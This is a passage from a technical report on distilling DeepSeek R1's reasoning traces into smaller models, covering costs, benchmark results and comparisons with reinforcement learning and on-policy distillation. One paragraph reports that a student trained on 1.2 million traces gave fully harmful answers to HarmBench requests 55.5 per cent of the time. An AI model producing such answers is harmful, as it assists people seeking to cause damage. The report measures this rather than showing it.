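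DeepSeek trained the six small models, which it describes as distilled from R1, on reasoning traces from the stage-two model and on other data, much of which came from V3 or V3's own training data. None of the data came from the finished R1, so the small models gained nothing from the final round of reinforcement learning, which turned the stage-three model into R1.

### What the samples cost

DeepSeek's cost table counts hours on Nvidia's H800 chips and assumes a rental price of $2 an hour:

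| | GPU-hours | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 | 69% |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 | 3.4% |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 | 28% |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 | |

Spread over the 804,745 samples, data creation took about 22 GPU-seconds and just under 1.25 cents per kept sample.

The table also allows a rough estimate of how much generated text DeepSeek discarded. Dividing 4.3 billion kept tokens by 5,000 GPU-hours gives about 240 tokens per second per GPU. DeepSeek's live service produced about 1,850 per second on the same kind of GPU. If the sampling ran at the live service's speed, DeepSeek generated nearly eight tokens for every one it kept. The true ratio could be lower, because the sampling may have run more slowly and the 5,000 hours probably include generating the cold-start data and the use of V3 to edit and judge text.

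The largest cost missing from the table is that of training the base model, V3. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimates that pre-training it took 2.66 million H800 hours, or about $5.3 million at the same rental price, which is 18 times the total in the table. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* gives a figure of about $6 million for the base model, in addition to the $294,000.

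DeepSeek also left out its preparatory work. It had tried the method on a 30-billion-parameter model using A100 chips. According to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, the company had not previously acknowledged owning A100s. It had also tried and abandoned two other approaches, one that scored individual reasoning steps and one based on tree search. DeepSeek left out human annotators' time as well.

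The compute used to train the students is also missing, but it can be estimated from the token counts. DeepSeek trained each student for two to three epochs, so by the 6N rule the 32-billion-parameter student needed between 1.7 × 10²¹ and 2.5 × 10²¹ operations. This would have taken between about 1,200 GPU-hours, assuming two epochs at the efficiency DeepSeek achieved in pre-training V3, and 4,600, assuming three epochs at 15 per cent utilisation. On the same assumptions, the smallest student would have taken between 60 and 220 GPU-hours, and all six together between 4,900 and 19,000.

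Generating the data therefore took about as much chip time as training the six students, or less. If only the 32-billion-parameter student had been trained, generating the data would have taken more chip time than the training.

### How well the students did

DeepSeek trained four of Alibaba's Qwen models and two of Meta's Llama models using only supervised fine-tuning. The table below gives percentages except in the last column, which gives a rating on the competitive programming site Codeforces. "Majority" is the percentage of problems for which the model's most common answer in 64 attempts was correct. MATH-500 contains 500 competition math problems, and GPQA Diamond contains very difficult science questions.

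| Model | Base model | AIME 2024 | AIME, majority | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B student | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 52.7 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 954 |
| Qwen 7B student | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 83.3 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 1189 |
| Llama 8B student | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 80.0 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 | 1205 |
| Qwen 14B student | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 80.0 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 | 1481 |
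| Qwen 32B student | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 83.3 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 1691 |
| Llama 70B student | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 86.7 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 1633 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | V3-Base | 39.2 | – | 90.2 | 59.1 | 36.2 | 1134 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | V3-Base | 79.8 | 86.7 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 2029 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | not public | 63.6 | 80.0 | 90.0 | 60.0 | 53.8 | 1820 |

DeepSeek did not publish scores for the six base models before distillation, so the gain from the traces can't be calculated directly. The nearest comparison is Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, which is one generation older than the 7B student's base model. It scored 7.9 per cent on AIME 2024, while the student scored 55.5 per cent.

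The 7B student beat DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, on both maths tests and both programming tests. It lost by 10 points on GPQA Diamond, which requires a lot of scientific knowledge as well as good reasoning. The 1.5B student also had mixed results against OpenAI's GPT-4o. It was well ahead on AIME (28.9 per cent against 9.3) but far behind on GPQA Diamond (33.8 against 49.9) and LiveCodeBench (16.9 against 32.9). Over 90 per cent of the training tokens were maths and programming, and a few billion tokens of worked problems may not teach a small model much chemistry.

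A student's performance depended on its base model as well as its size. The Llama 70B student had more than twice as many parameters as the Qwen 32B student but scored no higher on AIME and only 0.3 points higher on LiveCodeBench.

These results date from January 2025, and newer small models have overtaken them, but the method has spread. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) call trace distillation the standard recipe for capable small models, though they doubt that it is always the best use of compute. They had one teacher answer the same prompts with and without a reasoning trace, and trained students of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on each version. The traces made the outputs 5 to 20 times longer, so a developer who left them out could use a larger student for the same compute. At equal compute, the traces gave the best results only on open-ended tasks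 and only for students with at least 7 billion parameters. Even there, a mixture with 25 to 50 per cent reasoning data gave most of the benefit.

*Compress-Distill* (2026) uses a second model to rewrite the teacher's correct traces in shorter form before the student trains on them. This cut the training tokens to 12 to 30 per cent of the original number and made the students' own reasoning 3 to 19 times shorter, with some loss of accuracy. If DeepSeek's 4.3 billion tokens compressed equally well, they would shrink to 0.5 to 1.3 billion. The rewriting is itself inference, so the method further reduces the share of compute used for gradient updates.

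### The same 32B model, trained two ways

DeepSeek also checked whether a small model could reach the same level without a teacher. It took Qwen2.5-32B, the base of its 32B student, and trained it with RLVR on maths, programming and science problems for more than 10,000 steps. Each step used 32 problems with 16 rollouts each, so the model produced over 5 million rollouts, about eight times the number of reasoning traces in the distillation data. For comparison, DeepSeek listed QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from the Qwen team:

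| | AIME 2024 | AIME, majority | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B after RLVR | 47.0 | 60.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B after distillation | 72.6 | 83.3 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.0 | 60.0 | 90.6 | 54.5 | 41.9 |

The distilled model scored higher than the RLVR model on every test. With majority voting, it solved 25 of the 30 AIME problems and the RLVR model solved 18, so greater consistency on problems both models could solve doesn't fully explain the gap. This fits the finding by Yue and colleagues that distillation widens the range of problems a model can solve.

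DeepSeek did not publish the GPU-hours for the 32B RLVR run, but R1-Zero's training provides a reasonable basis for an estimate. R1-Zero has 37 billion active parameters, trained for about as many steps and took 101,000 GPU-hours. If the two runs had similar batches and trace lengths, the 32B run took roughly 87,000 GPU-hours, at least 19 times as many as training the distilled student.

The comparison is still a limited test of reinforcement learning, because DeepSeek tried only one recipe on one base model. The RLVR model started from raw pre-trained weights, as R1-Zero had, but DeepSeek found with R1 that training on a few thousand good traces first improved the result. Later comparisons on a shared base model have used better recipes.

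Model size also seems to limit what reinforcement learning can achieve on its own. DeepSeek first tried it on a dense model with 7 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and both began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in maths did better, reaching 22.3 per cent on AIME 2024 after about 10,000 steps, but this was still well under half the score of the distilled 7B student.

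### Reinforcement learning after distillation

In the January report, DeepSeek stated that it had also tried reinforcement learning on the distilled models and that this "yields significant further gains". It gave no scores and left further study to other researchers. DeepSeek dropped that sentence from the supplement's section on distillation and wrote only that adding reinforcement learning "could substantially boost model performance". According to both versions, the six released models had supervised fine-tuning alone, so their scores show the effect of the traces without reinforcement learning.

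The supplement includes one experiment in which DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a distilled model. To test the reward for keeping to one language, it trained the 7B student for about 5,000 steps, with and without that reward. It published the results only as curves, but the LiveCodeBench axis runs from 38 to 50 per cent and the student started at 37.6, so the training probably added at least several points. Reinforcement learning therefore still seems able to improve a model after distillation.

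### Who pays for the teacher

DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical, and that reinforcement learning on a small model takes enormous computing power and may still give a worse result than distillation. This is right for a developer that already has the traces, but those traces exist only because DeepSeek had used over 100,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning with a much larger model.

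If n students share a teacher that cost T, and training each one costs S, then each student costs T/n + S. Take S as 2,000 GPU-hours, within the range estimated above for a 32-billion-parameter student. The cost per student in GPU-hours then depends on what T includes:

| Students | Data creation only | Everything in DeepSeek's cost table | Cost table plus V3-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,000 | 149,000 | 2,809,000 |
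| 6 | 2,800 | 26,500 | 470,000 |
| 100 | 2,050 | 3,500 | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,005 | 2,150 | 4,800 |

If the RLVR run on Qwen2.5-32B did take 87,000 GPU-hours, building R1 would have taken more GPU-hours than training one student with reinforcement learning, but fewer than training two. If the run took only a quarter as long, the break-even point would be eight students. Including the compute used to train V3-Base raises the break-even point in the first case to 34 students. These figures somewhat understate the case for distillation because they ignore the better performance of its students and count R1's final round of reinforcement learning, which the students didn't use.

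Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion about pre-training. They trained students to match a teacher's probabilities on ordinary web text, with models of up to 12.6 billion parameters. Their formula for total compute adds up training the student, running the teacher and training the teacher, and either of the last two can be left out. When they left out both, distillation beat ordinary pre-training up to a certain amount of compute, which grew with student size. When they included the teacher's training, a single student always did better with ordinary pre-training. They advise distilling only when a teacher already exists or will have other uses.

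Even running the teacher can use a lot of electricity if only one small student benefits. In *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs*, Lambert and Luccioni (2026) measured the electricity used when a 32-billion-parameter teacher wrote new answers for an existing set of prompts. For a 1-billion-parameter student, the whole process took 16.65 kilowatt-hours, compared with 7.0 for fine-tuning on the answers already in the dataset. For a 13-billion-parameter student, it took 40.7 instead of 34.6. The teacher's answers helped the smallest student slightly and made the two larger ones worse. The comparison leaves out the energy R1 used to generate traces that were already in the maths dataset.

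DeepSeek built R1 to serve users, so the students could be treated as a by-product that required only the 5,000 hours of data creation and their own training. Outside developers are in nearly the same position because they can download R1's weights. People had done so 10.9 million times by the time of the *Nature* paper, according to Scientific American. These developers pay nothing for the teacher's training, but they have to generate their own traces because DeepSeek released only a sample of its training data.

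Distilling from a stronger model works only for developers behind the leader. DeepSeek wrote that progress beyond the current limits may still need stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. The six distilled models learned abilities that R1 had gained through reinforcement learning, and none matched R1 on any single-attempt test in the table.

Serving hardware could have handled only part of this work. Any cluster able to run the stage-two model could have generated the reasoning traces and sent back the text. Reinforcement learning also involves a lot of generation, but DeepSeek ran that generation on the training cluster. Its software loaded the model onto 512 H800s to write a batch of rollouts, cleared it from memory, and then loaded the training program on the same chips. Training the students also required training hardware, though not much. By the estimates above,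 64 H800s could have trained the 32-billion-parameter student in one to three days.

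## Distillation against reinforcement learning on the same base model

DeepSeek's comparison on Qwen2.5-32B favoured distillation over reinforcement learning, but it tested only one recipe for each. In the months after R1's release, other groups ran similar comparisons on open models, often with far fewer traces. Nearly all of them started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, so their work can be treated as one experiment on what each method adds to similar weights.

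### 920 old competition problems

In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) had R1 write one solution to each of the 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, and 85.4 per cent of the solutions were correct. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B for five epochs on all the solutions, including the wrong ones. They compared this model with SimpleRL, Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) and DAPO, which other groups had built from the same base by reinforcement learning alone. HMMT in the table is another American school competition, and all scores are percentages.

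| | Base model | SimpleRL | ORZ | DAPO | 920 R1 traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training problems | – | 8,000 | 57,000 | 17,000 | 920 |
| AIME 2024 | 16.8 | 27.3 | 41.9 | 50.6 | 61.2 |
| AIME 2024, pass@8 | 46.9 | 48.7 | 65.9 | 71.3 | 82.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.3 | 10.2 | 33.3 | 32.9 | 50.0 |
| HMMT 2025 | 1.9 | 5.4 | 20.9 | 13.8 | 34.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 34.9 | 48.4 | 57.7 | 48.7 | 60.0 |
| MATH-500 | 70.1 | 89.2 | 90.7 | 68.0 | 93.8 |
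| Tokens per AIME 2024 answer | 1,148 | 1,182 | 10,174 | 7,916 | 13,975 |

The distilled model also took much less compute to train, if one ignores the compute used to build the teacher. Hu and colleagues estimate that a typical reinforcement learning run of this size uses more than 64 chips for more than 48 hours, or over 3,000 GPU-hours. For distillation, they cut traces off at 16,384 tokens, so five epochs covered at most 75 million tokens. By the 6N rule, that is about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, or around 45 hours on one of their A800 chips at an assumed 30 per cent utilisation. Generating the traces would have taken R1 two or three GPU-hours at the speed of DeepSeek's live service.

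The comparison has some weaknesses. Hu and colleagues did not train the reinforcement learning models, and each had quirks. DAPO was trained only on problems with whole-number answers and sometimes gave a whole number when the answer was a fraction, which probably explains why it scored below the base model on MATH-500. AIME answers are always whole numbers, so this doesn't affect the AIME results. The base model's score also depends heavily on the prompt. It solved 16.8 per cent of AIME 2024 with the bare question, but only 4.7 per cent with the prompt that SimpleRL uses. SimpleRL's gain is therefore either 10 points or 23, depending on which baseline is used, and much of the larger figure may come from adapting to the prompt.

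To explain the result, Hu and colleagues looked at how the models write. The reinforcement learning models usually set out a numbered plan and follow it, as the base model does. The distilled model writes like R1, often using "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively", and often drops one approach for another. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o count two kinds of behaviour, trying a different angle and questioning the progress made so far. The distilled model showed both far more often than the other models did, and each appeared nearly eight times per answer on AIME 2024.

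They then blocked the distilled model from producing 16 of the typical words and phrases. Its AIME 2024 score fell from 61.2 to 50.3, and the counts of the two behaviours fell by about 40 per cent. Sometimes the model expressed the same doubts in Chinese instead, so it had learned more than a few stock phrases. However, the counts are per answer, and the distilled model's answers are much longer than the others', which leaves more room for both behaviours. The experiment doesn't separate the value of flexible reasoning from the value of working for longer.

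### Retesting the claims

Much of the evidence here comes from AIME, where each of the 30 questions is worth 3.3 points. These scores can be unreliable. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (April 2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues found that changing only the random seed moved a model's AIME 2024 score by up to 15 points, and running the same model on a different computing cluster moved it by up to 8. They retested many published models with the same software and averaged ten runs on each of the small competition benchmarks.

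Many gains from reinforcement learning shrank or disappeared in the retest. Open-RS, a set of three models trained from DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student, had reported improvements of 10 to 15 points. When retested, the three scored between 28.9 and 31.3 per cent on AIME 2024, against 28.7 for the original student. Of the models built on that student, only DeepScaleR improved clearly across the board. It scored 37.0 per cent on AIME 2024 and 30.3 per cent on AIME 2025, where the student had scored 22.3.

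Reinforcement learning helped models more when they had not been through distillation. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score from 64.3 per cent to between 76.5 and 79.4 per cent, but Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of that model scored 82.9 per cent. The gains on AIME 2024 mostly did not carry over to AIME 2025, which Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret as overfitting.

Models fine-tuned on reasoning traces held up better, beating their starting model on both years' problems, but they could still overfit. OpenThinker2 trained on about a million traces, yet it did worse on three of the six tests than its predecessor, which had trained on 114,000. Hochlehnert and colleagues point out that OpenThinker2's developers had not published scores on those three tests, and suspect that they had selected data to suit the tests they did report.

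The retest also didn't match the two methods for compute or data. It shows that fine-tuning gains were easier to reproduce in early 2025, but not that fine-tuning is the better method.

### From a thousand traces to a million

For a 32-billion-parameter model, most of the gain comes from the first thousand traces. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) gathered 59,029 questions and had a Gemini model write a trace for each. They removed badly formatted examples and questions that either of two Qwen2.5 models could already solve, then drew 1,000 from 50 subject areas, favouring long traces. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 H100 GPUs and raised its AIME 2024 score from 26.7 to 50.0 per cent. The score reached 56.7 per cent when the software also made the model reason for longer by inserting "Wait" whenever a trace was about to end.

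Training on all 59,000 traces took 394 GPU-hours instead of 7 and gave 53.3 per cent, one more problem out of 30. With so few problems, the true difference could be anywhere from 13 points worse to 20 points better. Training on 1,000 traces chosen at random gave only 36.7 per cent, so the selection mattered. To make that selection, Muennighoff and colleagues had to generate 59 traces for each one they used, so the small dataset saved training compute but no inference.

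The 920-problem study and DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student both started from the plain Qwen2.5-32B, so their results can be compared. Training on 920 traces raised the AIME 2024 score from 16.8 to 61.2 per cent, and training on DeepSeek's 800,000 samples raised it to 72.6 per cent. About 0.1 per cent of the data therefore gave 80 per cent of the gain, although the two teams tested their models slightly differently. Beyond the first thousand samples, each doubling of the data added a little over one point on average.

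Smaller models need many more traces. The scores in the next table come from a retest by Hochlehnert and colleagues, who measured them all in the same way. All the models started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Model | Traces | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0 | 12.3 | 7.3 | 52.8 | 77.1 |
| s1.1 | 1,000 | 19.0 | 21.0 | 59.5 | 80.8 |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 20.3 | 18.0 | 60.2 | 84.7 |
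| OpenThinker | 114,000 | 30.5 | 26.0 | 71.4 | 88.3 |
| OpenThinker2 | about 1 million | 53.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 | 81.6 |

On AIME 2024, a thousand traces added about 7 points and a million added 41. Over that range, scores rose by an average of more than 3 points per doubling, with most of the improvement at the upper end. But the questions and selection methods changed from one row to the next, so the number of traces isn't the only cause.

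*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), from the project behind the OpenThinker models, provides a cleaner test. The team trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on either 100,000 traces from their third dataset or all 1.2 million. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 15.0 per cent to 54.3 with the smaller set and 69.0 with the larger. GPQA Diamond rose from 24.6 to 51.0 and then only to 53.7, and MATH-500 from 70.8 to 89.0 and then 90.0.

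In all of these experiments, the gain from each additional trace falls steeply as the dataset grows. At a million traces, the 7-billion-parameter model was still gaining about 4 points on AIME with each doubling of the data, but on MATH-500 it had little left to gain after 100,000. Data quality affects scores at every dataset size. With 100,000 traces from the third dataset, the model came within about 6 points of OpenThinker2, which had used ten times as many.

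In *Unlocking the Potential of Reinforcement Learning in Improving Reasoning Models*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached a limit much sooner. They fine-tuned on 30,000, 60,000 and 120,000 traces from Alibaba's QwQ and saw no further improvement after 60,000. When they added reinforcement learning, the models kept improving up to 120,000 traces.

### Eight weeks on 16 chips, two days on 512

Guha and colleagues also published their computing time, which most groups leave out. Generating the 1.2 million traces with QwQ-32B took 22,000 hours on H100s. Training the student took 25,000 hours on A100s, which have about a third of the arithmetic speed. Generation therefore used well over twice as much compute as training.

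The arithmetic suggests instead that training took more compute than generating the traces. A sample of the traces averaged about 11,600 tokens, which would make 14 billion tokens in total. Generating them takes about 9 × 10²⁰ operations by the 2N rule, and training a 7-billion-parameter student on them for five epochs takes more than three times as many. Generation ran at roughly 175 tokens per second per chip, a tenth of the rate of DeepSeek's service with a model of similar active size, so a well-tuned system could have produced the same text much faster.

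Trace generation and training also ran on very different machines. Sixteen separate computers with one chip each generated the traces, which would have taken about eight weeks at 22,000 GPU-hours. Hardware used for serving models could easily have done this work. Training ran on 512 connected chips for about two days.

### What made a good set of traces

Guha and colleagues ran over a thousand smaller experiments to choose their recipe, typically changing one step at a time and training on 31,600 traces. Each set of traces cost about $300, or one cent a trace, when they used R1 through DeepSeek's paid service.

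The choice of questions made a large difference. For programming, questions from two good sources gave an average score of 41.3 per cent across eight tests, while a mixture of 16 sources gave 36.4. Sampling 16 answers to each question worked about as well as finding 16 times as many questions, so the final 1.2 million traces needed only about 75,000 questions. *OpenMMReasoner* (2025) reports a similar benefit from sampling more answers to problems that combine text and images, where going from one to eight answers per question raised the average score from 50.5 to 55.2.

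Filtering out wrong answers didn't help. In the maths experiments, training on traces that a GPT model had approved gave a score of 40.0 per cent, against 41.6 for a random selection. The self-training methods described earlier depend on a check, probably because their samplers are weaker. R1 and QwQ are right most of the time, and their failed attempts still contain many sound steps. Only 53.6 per cent of the answers in the s1 dataset were correct. A developer with a strong teacher therefore needs to discard little of its output. The finding may not hold for larger students. In an earlier OpenThoughts experiment, checking answers lowered the 7-billion-parameter student's average from 45.0 to 41.9 but raised the 32-billion-parameter student's from 62.1 to 64.5.

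A higher-scoring model wasn't always a better teacher. R1 beat QwQ on average, but students trained on QwQ's traces scored 2 to 3 points higher than those trained on R1's. When the team used Claude 3.7 to rewrite the s1 traces, the resulting model scored 40.0 per cent on AIME 2024, against 56.7 with R1's version. Still, a much better teacher usually produces a better student. Sky-T1 and Bespoke-Stratos both fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 traces from nearly the same questions. Sky-T1 scored 43.3 per cent on AIME 2024 with traces from an early version of QwQ, while Bespoke-Stratos scored 63.3 with traces from R1.

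Shortening the traces can badly hurt the student. Guha and colleagues cut the passages of self-correction from 12,000 traces, which reduced the average length from 11,593 tokens to 328. The student's AIME 2024 score fell from 34.0 per cent to 5.0, which is lower than before any training. Keeping the self-correction but dropping every trace over 8,192 tokens also hurt, though that left fewer traces to learn from. Students trained on the rewritten traces in *Compress-Distill* lost much less, so the method of shortening matters.

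The training also made the model less safe. On HarmBench, a set of requests that a model should refuse, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave a fully harmful answer 14.5 per cent of the time, and the student trained on 1.2 million traces did so 55.5 per cent of the time. None of the traces dealt with refusing requests.

### Teaching a skill or bringing one out

Muennighoff and colleagues hypothesize that a model was already exposed to a great deal of reasoning in the trillions of tokens of its pre-training, and that fine-tuning on a thousand worked problems activates that reasoning rather than teaching the model mathematics.

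Two results fit the idea that distillation draws on knowledge the base model already has. Training on wrong solutions works nearly as well as training on right ones, which would be strange if the student were learning facts from them. Training on the 920 AIME solutions, which contained no chemistry or biology, also raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on GPQA Diamond from 34.9 to 60.0 per cent. Part of that gain must come from learning the expected answer format, because the instruction-tuned version of the model scores 49.0 without any traces. The remaining 11 points are harder to explain unless the base model already had the scientific knowledge.

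Other results suggest that the traces add something the base model couldn't easily produce. On HMMT, the base model solved 10.0 per cent of problems when given eight attempts at each, while the distilled model solved 34.6 per cent in one. Muennighoff and colleagues took a vote over up to 64 answers from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and the result was still below s1's. These tests aren't quite fair to the base model, because eight of its short attempts contain fewer tokens than one answer from the distilled model. They also use far fewer attempts than the hundreds or thousands in the pass@k dispute.

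The most likely explanation is that small datasets teach a model to write at length, check its work and start again, which lets it do much more with the mathematics it already knows. If so, a thousand traces should help a stronger model more. They raised the 32-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 score by about 23 points and the 7-billion-parameter model's by 7, though the smaller model used traces from a different teacher.

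The 7-billion-parameter model kept improving up to a million traces, which suggests that models do learn new material from large datasets. An experiment with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had much less mathematical knowledge than its Qwen counterpart, suggests the same. Guha and colleagues trained both on the same 100,000 traces, and Llama's MATH-500 score rose from 43.2 to 83.8 per cent, only 5 points below Qwen's. Learning to check its work could hardly account for all of Llama's gain.

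The students' skills can also be brittle. Guha and colleagues tested distilled models on versions of simple puzzles that differed only in details such as the numbers. OpenThinker-32B solved some versions nearly every time and another almost never.

### Where reinforcement learning came out ahead

Some comparisons favour reinforcement learning over distillation. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained small base models on the same maths questions by each method. Reinforcement learning gave higher accuracy in almost every case, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B the exception. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning did best.

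Differences in teacher strength probably explain much of the disagreement. R1 is far stronger than any of the base models that learned from it. The main teacher in the 2026 comparison was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with the SimpleRL method. Even the 32-billion-parameter model trained that way scored only 27.3 per cent in Hu and colleagues' tests. A student has much less to gain from such a teacher, and reinforcement learning can take it to a similar level directly.

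The length of the traces supports the same conclusion. SimpleRL's 32-billion-parameter model writes about 1,200 tokens per AIME answer, hardly more than its base model, while students of R1 write more than ten times as many. If the 14-billion-parameter teacher wrote in the same style, its traces contained few of the long self-corrections that proved valuable in the OpenThoughts experiments.

The 2026 comparison also used easier tests. Small models solve its school word problems and MATH-type questions often enough to give reinforcement learning plenty of correct attempts to reinforce. The base models rarely solve AIME and HMMT problems, so a good teacher's traces help more there.

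Student size alone is a weaker explanation. DeepSeek found distillation far ahead for a 7-billion-parameter model too, but in the April 2025 retest the two methods scored about the same at that size. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on 1,000 traces scored 19.0 per cent on AIME 2024, and the best model trained by reinforcement learning from the plain Qwen2.5-7B scored 19.7 per cent. The distilled model had the advantage of starting from the instruction-tuned version.

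That advantage shows how much prior training can distort these comparisons. SimpleRL raised the plain 7-billion-parameter base model's MATH-500 score from 64.6 to 77.9 per cent, but Alibaba's instruction-tuned version already scored 77.1. In a study that starts from the plain base, the measured gains from reinforcement learning will therefore include some that ordinary instruction tuning also provides. Starting from a heavily distilled model leaves less room for reinforcement learning to improve the score.

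Reinforcement learning recipes have also improved since the retest. Guha and colleagues measured two later models, AceReason and Skywork-OR1, whose developers had applied reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student. The student averaged 42.9 per cent over twelve tests, and the two models averaged 52.9 and 51.6. Reinforcement learning on a distilled model can give large gains, though a model fine-tuned on the 1.2 million OpenThoughts traces averaged slightly more, at 55.3.

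### Alternating the two

Cao and colleagues combined distillation and reinforcement learning in Sky-T1-7B, which they built from Qwen2.5-Math-7B before R1 came out. They fine-tuned the base model on 5,000 correct traces from QwQ, then ran reinforcement learning for 44 hours on eight H100s, generating about 130,000 rollouts. They sampled 5,000 correct traces from the resulting model and fine-tuned the original base on these and the 5,000 from QwQ. Finally, they ran a second round of reinforcement learning with about 120,000 rollouts. The finished model scored 10.4 points higher than the base on AIME 2024 and 33.2 points higher on MATH-500. It also beat OpenThinker-7B, which was trained on over 100,000 traces from R1, on average across four maths tests.

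In experiments by Yue and colleagues, fine-tuning on a stronger model's traces widened the range of problems the base model could solve, while reinforcement learning mostly raised its accuracy on the first attempt. This would explain why distillation is a good starting point for reinforcement learning, which can then find successes to reward on more problems.

Before the second fine-tuning, Cao and colleagues also trained the original base model on only the 5,000 traces from their reinforcement-learned model, a few thousand pages of text. The resulting model matched or beat its teacher on all four tests without any reinforcement learning of its own. The teacher's reinforcement learning had taken about 350 GPU-hours.

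## On-policy distillation in Qwen3 and at Thinking Machines Lab

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives a model only one score per attempt, and trace distillation trains it on text that another model wrote. On-policy distillation avoids both drawbacks because the student writes the text and the teacher scores every token. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, and *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025), a post from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, quantify what this method saves. Developers of larger models also use it to merge several specialist teachers into one student.

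### A score for every token

The developer needs a student, a teacher that gives access to its token probabilities, and a set of problems. The problems don't need answer keys, because the teacher's probabilities replace the check. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The student samples attempts at a batch of problems, as in RLVR. The software records the probability p that the student gave to each token it wrote.
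2. The teacher processes each attempt in a single forward pass, which yields its own probability q for every one of those tokens. It generates no text.
3. The software scores each token as ln q − ln p. The score is positive where the teacher's probability is higher than the student's, and negative where it is lower.
4. A gradient update makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. The updated student then writes the next batch.

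Suppose the student answers 17 × 24 with "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 58, total 398". Three of its tokens might score like this:

| Token | Student's probability p | Teacher's probability q | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "58" | 0.30 | 0.03 | −2.30 |
| "total" | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.18 |
| "398" | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |

Almost the whole penalty falls on "58", where the mistake happened. The final answer is also wrong, but it follows from the line before, so it gets a slightly positive score. RLVR would give every token in this attempt the same negative weight, including the correct "340". Thinking Machines Lab shows the same pattern in a real example, where a small Qwen model treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as ordinary arithmetic. The teacher most heavily penalised the phrases that led the student to its mistake, and did not penalise the wrong final answer.

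The quantity that these updates reduce is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. At one position in the text it is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) × ln(p(v) ÷ q(v)),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Say that after "17 × 4 =" the student gives 0.60 to "68", 0.30 to "58" and 0.10 to some third token, and the teacher gives them 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02. The three terms are −0.28, 0.69 and 0.16, so the divergence is about 0.58. It would be zero if the two models agreed.

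Scoring only the token the student drew gives the same result on average, because the student draws each token with probability p. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* that scoring one token, which takes less compute, worked about as well as comparing the models on up to 64 of the student's most likely tokens.

The divergence is called "reverse" because the student's probabilities weight the sum. Fine-tuning on a teacher's traces weights it by the teacher's probabilities instead, so the student trains only on text the teacher would generate. If the student later makes a mistake the teacher never makes, it hasn't been trained to continue from there. Such a mistake becomes more likely as the trace gets longer. A student that makes one every thousand tokens on average has only a 2 per cent chance of generating 4,000 tokens without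 one.

Thinking Machines Lab compares the three methods to ways of learning chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing whole games and learning only who won. Trace distillation is like watching a grandmaster play from positions that a novice seldom reaches. On-policy distillation is like having a coach grade each of the novice's own moves.

### Qwen's 1,800 GPU-hours

The Qwen team trained its largest Qwen3 models in four stages, two of which used reinforcement learning. It trained six smaller models, with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, by distillation instead. It first fine-tuned them on answers from larger models, then used on-policy distillation from either Qwen3-32B or the 235-billion-parameter flagship.

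To compare methods, the team took an 8-billion-parameter student that had finished the fine-tuning. It trained one copy with reinforcement learning and another with on-policy distillation, using only maths and programming problems. All scores are percentages:

| | Shared start | After reinforcement learning | After on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 55.0 | 67.6 | 74.4 |
| AIME 2024, pass@64 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
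| AIME 2025 | 42.8 | 55.5 | 65.5 |
| AIME 2025, pass@64 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 86.7 |
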